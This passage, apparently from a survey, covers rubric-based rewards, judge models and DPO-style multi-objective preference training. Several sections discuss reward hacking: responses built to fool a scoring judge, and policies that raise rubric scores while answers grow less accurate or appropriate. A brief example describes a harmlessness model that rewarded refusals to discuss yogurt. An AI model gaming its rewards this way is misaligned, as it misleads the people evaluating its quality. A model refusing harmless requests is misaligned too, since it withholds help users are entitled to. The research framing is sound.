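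One remedy is to leave less to the judge, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did for questions about images in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. When a criterion has an exact answer, such as the time shown on a clock, a language model only extracts the value from the response, and a program checks it. The model doesn't see the correct value, which it might copy, or the image, which it might use to work out the answer itself and then credit the response for it. A judge handles the remaining criteria. Failing an essential criterion can cancel the whole reward, much like the gated rewards described earlier.

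The scoring model was tested on 1,000 deliberately bad responses. The table shows how often it gave undeserved credit to two kinds of these responses, and how accurate it was on ordinary ones.

| Setup | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Undeserved credit: no final answer | Undeserved credit: designed to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Judge can see the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
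| Nothing hidden | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No exact checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses hardly changed and was highest without the exact checks. As with reward models, a test on familiar responses is weak evidence of how accurate a judge will be when a policy is optimized to exploit its mistakes. The full method still gave undeserved credit to nearly a fifth of the responses designed to fool it.

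The trained policies improved too. Their average on 15 benchmarks started at 73.5, and training on one dataset raised it to 78.1 with rubrics and 76.4 with a check of the final answer alone. With two other training datasets, rubrics averaged 1.3 and 0.8 points higher than the answer check. Yu and colleagues used the same benchmarks to pick the best checkpoint of each run, so all the averages are somewhat optimistic, but they did this for both methods.

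### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, using a stronger judge in training did not solve every problem. Frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers when they compared them using the rubrics, but preferred the starting model's answers when they compared them without the rubrics. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. Since the frontier models also favored the trained policy when they used the rubrics, the likely cause is the content of the rubrics rather than the training judge's mistakes.

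Many of the criteria were met if a response contained something specific, such as a list of side effects. A policy can satisfy more of these by writing more. If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing an error, a 10-sentence reply has at least one error 40% of the time, and a 40-sentence reply 87% of the time. Unless a criterion covers accuracy in general, these errors don't lower the longer reply's score. Mahmoud's group found that higher scores on such criteria correlated with longer answers, more claims and lower overall quality, although this doesn't prove the cause.

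*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even sharper split between measured and unmeasured qualities in medical consultations. Training on a weighted average of criteria raised the policy's coverage of the required content by 5 points, but its appropriateness, which the training rubric did not measure, fell by 28 points to less than half its starting level. When two judges from different model families compared the answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

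Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers worse. In the same study, both judges preferred the trained policy in dialogue and writing, but they disagreed on science. Medical advice may be unusually vulnerable because a reply can include every recommended item and still be wrong for the patient. The measured loss was smaller when the judge came from the same model family as the training judge, so developers should use an unrelated model, or preferably people, to check for this damage.

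Creative writing shows a milder version of the problem. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction against a fixed rubric. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the policy's win rate against the starting model leveled off early. They then trained separate policies on single criteria, such as a coherent plot. Performance on the chosen criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined.

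They address this by changing the rubric before the decline begins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, compares stories in pairs instead of rating them separately. The resulting policy won 73.9% of comparisons with the starting model on one fiction benchmark, against 57.5% for the policy trained on a fixed rubric. Three professional annotators also preferred its stories over those of the starting model 70.5% of the time. The annotators didn't compare its stories with the fixed-rubric policy's, so the evidence for that comparison comes only from model judges.

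*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the rubric varies during training. When Motwani and colleagues tried this in their own setup, it raised the win rate from 57.5% to 65.7% on one fiction benchmark but lowered it from 61.1% to 55.4% on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training.

A developer can also stop training early, and Mahmoud's group found a way to decide when without a panel of judges. They showed the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities moved closer together as the policy learned what the rubric required. With the weaker judge, they stopped converging at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising to the end. This signal takes little compute, but it measures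 how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect omissions in the rubric.

### Readable criteria and unwritten judgment

The strongest argument for rubrics is that people can read and correct them. The harmlessness model that rewarded refusals to discuss yogurt produced scores without explanations, but a written criterion such as "refuses any request about health" would have been easy to notice and change.

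Rubrics can also benefit from a small amount of human effort. On RubricBench, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 75% of the time with two human criteria per prompt, compared with 58% using its own full rubric. Experts may not need to write criteria for every prompt. In Motwani's medical experiment, 13 general criteria, introduced gradually, improved HealthBench scores by 14.6%, slightly more than the 13.5% from prompt-specific rubrics. This differs from Scale AI's result for generic criteria, perhaps because the 13 came from HealthBench's own rubrics. When only a few experts on a value are available, asking them to write and revise a short list of criteria is more realistic than asking them for thousands of comparisons.

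Rubrics leave out judgments that people can't easily put into words. A reader can prefer one story to another without being able to say why, and a checklist misses this preference even though a pairwise comparison would record it. The experiments fit this explanation, since pairwise comparisons improved results considerably on fiction but made little difference on HealthBench, where it is easier to check whether an answer lists the side effects of a drug. Written criteria are therefore best suited to qualities that a judge can check in the text, and weakest for tone, taste and whether advice fits a particular person.

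Rubrics also depend on the judge's own values. The criterion "avoids playing down the loss" doesn't specify whether "he lived a long life" is comforting or dismissive, so the judge model decides, thousands of times, and nobody reviews most of its decisions. Choosing the principles fairly, as discussed in the previous section, doesn't remove this influence. If the developer switches to a newer judge, the same rubric may reward different answers.

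## Training on preferences without a reward model

Rubrics and model judges still supply a score for training, whereas direct methods train the policy on people's choices between responses. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs only supervised training on a fixed set of comparisons, so it takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps generating new responses for a reward model to score. Omitting the reward model also seems to avoid its errors.

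### How a policy can stand in for a reward model

DPO starts from the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which a response y has a probability of

starting probability × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = τ × log( policy's probability / starting probability ) + τ × log Z

Every policy therefore implies a reward, namely the one for which it would be the best policy. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) calls this the induced reward. Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards:

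implied lead of response 1 = τ × (log ratio for response 1 − log ratio for response 2)

DPO puts this lead into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of r₁ − r₂, then adjusts the policy to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If τ is 0.5 and training has multiplied the ratio of response 1's probability to response 2's by about 7.4, the implied lead is one point, and the formula predicts that 73% of annotators prefer response 1.

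Like ordinary reward models, the derivation assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. It also assumes that the policy can give every response any probability, independently of the rest. A real language model can't, because it computes all its probabilities from the same parameters and there are far more possible responses than parameters.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so training can make both responses less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. The comparisons don't determine which other responses gain the lost probability.

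### From one objective to several

The simplest way to extend DPO to multiple objectives is to run it once per objective. *VC-Soup* (2026) does this, training a specialist model on each value's dataset. Another way is to train on a weighted sum of the objectives' DPO losses.

MODPO, from *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), was an influential early version, but it didn't do away with reward models. It trains on comparisons for one objective and takes the other objectives' scores from reward models. With two objectives, it fits the comparisons using

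lead on objective 1 = (implied lead − w₂ × reward model's lead on objective 2) / w₁

Scoring errors affect MODPO just as they affect a weighted sum. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of one half, and the chosen response leads by one point on helpfulness but the harmlessness model puts it one point behind. The implied lead is zero, so training leaves the odds between the responses unchanged. If the responses were actually equally harmless, the implied lead should have been half a point.

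### Gradients that pull in different directions

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method that needs no reward model for any objective. RACO computes a DPO loss for each objective from that objective's own comparisons. A step against the gradient of a loss, gᵢ, lowers that loss fastest. A step against the weighted average of the gradients, g₀, can lower one loss while raising another.

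RACO therefore adds a correction. It looks for the update that does most for whichever objective would otherwise improve least, while staying within a set distance of g₀. The solution is a mix of the objectives' gradients, and the update becomes

g₀ + c × (length of g₀) × (mix / length of mix)

where c, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. Take two gradients of length 1 that point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.6, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The table shows the first-order change in each loss per unit of step size.

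| Update | Loss on objective 1 | Loss on objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | −0.68 | +0.28 |
| RACO, c = 0.4 | −0.51 | 0.00 |
| RACO, c = 0.8 | −0.34 | −0.28 |

The correction can favor the less important objective too strongly, so RACO limits each objective's share of the mix to its assigned weight. If the mix is half and half and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the shares become 0.5 and 0.2. This clipping has no effect in the table because the mix there consists entirely of the second gradient, so clipping only shortens it and the formula then rescales it.

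Chen and colleagues prove that if the losses are smooth and the steps small enough, any point where RACO settles is a critical point of the weighted loss, so the method takes the weights into account. The point is also Pareto-critical, meaning that no small change would lower every loss at once. With positive weights, every critical point of the weighted loss is Pareto-critical, and plain weighted training is directed at the same points, so the theorem doesn't show that RACO ends up somewhere better. The theorem's bound on the remaining gradient is also about 1.7 times as large at c = 0.8 as with no correction, and it has no term for the noise from training on small batches. A second theorem shows that with two objectives, clipping never reduces the guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss at each step, and increases it when both gradients have a share in the mix and clipping changes their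 balance.

The case for RACO rests more on its experiments. The first used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Human labels determined which summary was better in quality, and the shorter summary counted as more concise. The two labels conflicted in 60% of pairs. With unequal weights, weighted DPO and AMoPO, a newer reward-free method, generally improved the more heavily weighted objective but worsened the other, while RACO improved both on Qwen3-4B. RACO also had the best Pareto front on Llama 3.1 8B, and on both models when faithfulness replaced conciseness.

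The second experiment trained four Qwen and Gemma models on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's answers with those of the two rival methods. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates from 53% to 77%. With equal weights it won five, with rates from 47% to 71%. With a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness it lost three, one with a rate of 43%. Chen and colleagues explain that RACO gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness in those cases. That may be a good trade in general, but those weights, like the judge's instructions, put harmlessness first.

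These results are good evidence that RACO handles conflicting gradients better than a weighted sum of losses. They don't show that it avoids the limit set by poor reward models, because the study didn't compare it with any method that uses a reward model. The labels can also be poor proxies, since a rule that always prefers the shorter summary will do so even when that summary leaves out the main point.

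### Training only where the objectives agree

A developer can choose data that produce fewer conflicts instead of correcting the gradients. In *Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a pair reward-consistent if the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one on every objective. The 2025 preprint reports that 40% of HelpSteer2 pairs fail this test, while the conference version, *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (2026), reports 60%.

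The argument for such pairs comes from MODPO's gradient. Its direction for a given pair is always toward the chosen response, and the second objective changes only its size. At the start of training, the size is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp( −(w₂/w₁) × lead on objective 2 ))

With equal weights, this is 0.73 if the chosen response leads by one point on objective 2, 0.50 if the responses are level and 0.27 if it trails by one point. A contested pair therefore still trains the policy toward the response that is worse on objective 2, but less strongly. Xu and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, the second increases the update only if the pair is consistent. Their claim that the same holds for three objectives is wrong. With equal weights, a two-point lead on the second objective outweighs a one-point deficit on the third, so the update grows even though the pair is inconsistent.

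They tested the idea by taking a Llama 3 model they had already trained for harmlessness and training it further on helpfulness comparisons from UltraFeedback. Llama Guard 3 judged whether its answers to harmful requests were harmless, and GPT-4o compared its helpfulness with that of the original model.

| Pairs used for helpfulness training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
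| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Contested pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but produced only a fifth of the helpfulness gain, perhaps partly because there were fewer such pairs. Xu and colleagues therefore generated more. The original model wrote eight new responses to each prompt, and reward models scored these and the original two on every objective. The researchers then kept the consistent pair with the largest score gap. The scores came from either ArmoRM or the rewards implied by policies trained with DPO.

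The next table shows results from training on both objectives at once, with ArmoRM supplying the scores.

| Method | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| GRPO on the average reward | 90.2% | 74.0% |
| DPO on new pairs, no consistency rule | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| DPO on new consistent pairs | 96.3% | 77.0% |

The last method's average on the two measures is 23 points higher than that of DPO on the original pairs. Without the consistency rule, the gain is still 18 points, so most of it came from using a reward model to pick pairs from new responses. ArmoRM's judgments determine what the policy learns, even though the loss function contains no reward model. On WildJailbreak, a harder safety test, only 66.5% of answers were harmless, though this was still better than the two strongest competing methods.

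*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) also selects comparisons for DPO. Its method raised the average reward more than the three other selection methods did in all nine settings, which had up to five objectives, but it produced the highest reward for the worst objective in only seven.

### What filtering leaves out

In the painkiller example at the beginning, response A was the most helpful, C the most harmless, and B a compromise. None beats another on both objectives, so a consistency filter would discard every pair. If a fourth response is worse than B on both, the filter keeps the pair of B and the fourth response, and the policy learns to prefer B. It learns nothing about whether to prefer B to A or C. No two responses on the Pareto front form a consistent pair, so consistent pairs can move a policy toward the front but give little guidance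 on which point along it to aim for.

In Xu and colleagues' method, the weights still affect which consistent pair has the largest gap. Increasing the weight on helpfulness from 0.2 to 0.8 raised the win rate from 71.1% to 78.8% and lowered the share of harmless answers from 97.5% to 93.8%. This control is useful, but the policy gets no direct examples of the choices the weights are supposed to settle.

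On HelpSteer2, requiring consistent pairs made answers less helpful but more often harmless. Choosing the pair with the largest helpfulness gap, consistent or not, gave a helpfulness win rate of 69.6% and 70.0% harmless answers. With the consistency rule and otherwise the same method, the figures were 62.9% and 84.2%. Putting a few mildly contested pairs back can recover some helpfulness. On UltraFeedback, a 10% addition raised the win rate from 71.1% to 73.0% and lowered harmlessness from 84.4% to 82.1%, while a 20% addition lowered harmlessness to 75.0%.

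Filtering narrows the range of requests the preference data cover, though it did not make the wording noticeably more repetitive than in the unfiltered new pairs. Requests for medication advice or political jokes may disappear while easy requests remain, and a policy's behavior on the missing cases will then depend mostly on its starting model.

### Math, human values and tutoring together

Some objectives can be checked exactly, and it seems wasteful to treat them like matters of taste. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents MAHALO, a framework that handles both kinds of objective. The model has one shared network and a separate output layer, or head, for each objective. DPO trains each head on its own comparisons, and training any head also updates the shared network. A user can choose one head or mix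 the outputs of several.

A process reward model, which scores the steps of a response instead of only the finished answer, can also guide generation. The language model generates several candidates for the next step, and the highest-scoring one becomes part of the response.

Shen and colleagues ran tests on math problems, general prompts from UltraFeedback, and 1,362 dialogues in which an AI tutor teaches Python. The table covers the math and tutoring tests.

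| Method | Math: accuracy | Math: engagement | Tutoring: accuracy | Tutoring: engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1% | 50.1% | 65.6% | 32.2% |
| DPO on pooled comparisons | 72.5% | 71.6% | 70.4% | 44.6% |
| MODPO | 72.8% | 73.7% | 70.5% | 36.0% |
| Separate heads, averaged | 72.5% | 87.3% | 68.9% | 45.1% |
| Same, guided toward accuracy | 80.0% | 85.5% | 71.6% | 38.0% |

Separate heads greatly improved engagement in math, but training hardly changed accuracy. Most of the accuracy gain came from guidance during generation. In tutoring, guidance toward accuracy also reduced engagement.

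Separate heads helped most when labels conflicted. On UltraFeedback comparisons where helpfulness and honesty favored different responses, pooled DPO lowered the honesty score from 0.30 to 0.07 and the helpfulness score from 0.58 to 0.34. The averaged heads reached 0.35 for honesty and 0.61 for helpfulness, and MODPO did nearly as well, with 0.34 and 0.61. Pooled DPO failed because of how it combined the objectives, which trained the same output layer on contradictory labels.

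Almost every other part of the framework still uses learned scores. Process reward models labeled some of the training pairs. A language model, calibrated on a few human ratings, judged engagement. In tutoring, it judged unfinished dialogues, because seeing how each one would continue requires a real student. Reward models guided generation on the UltraFeedback prompts and graded helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The tutoring results are a process reward model's scores for a simulated student's next reply, so even their "accuracy" is a learned estimate. The math accuracy figures are the most trustworthy because they depend on known answers.

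### The same errors in a different place

Training directly on preference comparisons removes the errors that arise when a reward model summarizes them imperfectly, but any errors in the comparisons themselves remain. Neither this nor any other method can recover distinctions that are missing from its data.

Suppose 88% of careful annotators prefer one response to another, which corresponds to a two-point lead in reward. If rushed labeling flips 20% of the labels at random, the share falls to 73% and the lead shrinks to one point. A reward model and a DPO policy will both learn the smaller lead. If annotators consistently prefer confident answers, both will learn that preference too.

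An objective without preference comparisons has no DPO loss, so RACO can't protect it. DPO also doesn't resolve disagreement in the preference data, because a sufficiently flexible DPO policy fits the same Bradley–Terry model as a reward model and so implies the same Borda ranking. Direct methods can also overoptimize, as the GPT-4 evaluations described earlier showed.

The rule for combining objectives can still give one of them the wrong influence. If a developer pools 60,000 helpfulness comparisons with 3,000 about honesty and gives each comparison equal weight, helpfulness counts for 20 times as much in the loss. Averaging the loss within each objective first, as MAHALO does, prevents this imbalance.

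Errors are also harder to find and correct without a separate reward model. Researchers could trace the refusals about yogurt to the first harmlessness model's scores by rescoring the answers with a second one. With DPO, a developer can compute the implied reward from the policy and its starting model, and test how well it ranks new pairs. But that reward is part of the policy, so correcting it means changing the data and retraining the policy. A separate reward model kept for checking would help, as long as its errors differ from those in the training comparisons.

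Gans identifies an exception to the argument for keeping preferences separate from training. Separation preserves flexibility only if people apply their preferences well afterwards. If that takes too much effort, building the preferences into training can be better. Like the theorem described earlier, this result supports the comparison only by analogy.

### When wrong assumptions hurt one method more

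*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with two-stage RLHF, which trains a reward model first. It measures each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. The results in the table assume Bradley–Terry preferences, unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. "Can represent" means some setting of the model's parameters would be exactly right.

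| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win |

The main argument for direct training is the third row, where the reward model is too simple but the policy isn't, so the reward model loses information that DPO would have kept. In the last row, the two methods tie if the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the policy can imply. In that case, a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training can sometimes beat both.

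Shi and colleagues argue that the policy usually has a harder task than the reward model. A reward model only has to judge a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token according to how well the rest of the response is likely to turn out. A small reward model can therefore be adequate when a policy of the same size is not.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a simple example of what happens when the policy is too limited. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy starts out equally likely to give each. Its only adjustable number makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, or the reverse. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, and every label follows the true rewards.

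DPO fits these comparisons by making the first response more likely, which lowers the probability of the best response. With τ = 1, that probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.85. A two-stage method that had learned the true rewards would adjust the policy in the opposite direction. The limited policy and the lopsided choice of pairs cause the failure, not bad labels.

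Real language models have billions of adjustable numbers, so such a stark reversal is unlikely to be typical. The paper's general analysis also covers only policies that stay close to the starting model. Still, the paper shows that the choice of which pairs to label can affect DPO even when every label is sound. The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds variables to the loss. It matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

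Theory gives some support for using a reward model when data is limited, but the proven advantage depends on an ideal estimator rather than a computationally practical one. Shi and colleagues analyze a two-token task in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, an ideal estimator that exploits this simplicity reduces the reward model's squared error to about k log(d)/n. DPO's error is at least about d/n, because its implied reward mixes the simple reward with the starting model's probabilities. This lower bound for DPO holds only when n is at least about d², and at that size the guarantee for a computationally practical estimator, √(k log(d)/n), is no better than DPO's lower bound.

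Their small-scale experiments agree with the theory. They used GPT-2 Large and treated an existing harmlessness model's scores as the truth. RLHF performed better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO performed better when they restricted the reward model instead. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separately trained reward models outperformed DPO's implied rewards as data became scarcer. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), reports simulations with 500 samples in which RLHF's advantage grew as the assumptions became less accurate, but only with larger reward models. With the smallest, both methods deteriorated about equally.

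In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why two-stage training often works better than training directly on preferences, even though a reward model can only lose information from the preference data. Their best-supported explanation is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple check from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that do well on it. This suggests that a reward model is most useful for objectives such as following exact instructions, where a fault is easy to spot in a finished response. It should help less with objectives such as good long-term advice, where judging a response may be as hard as writing it.
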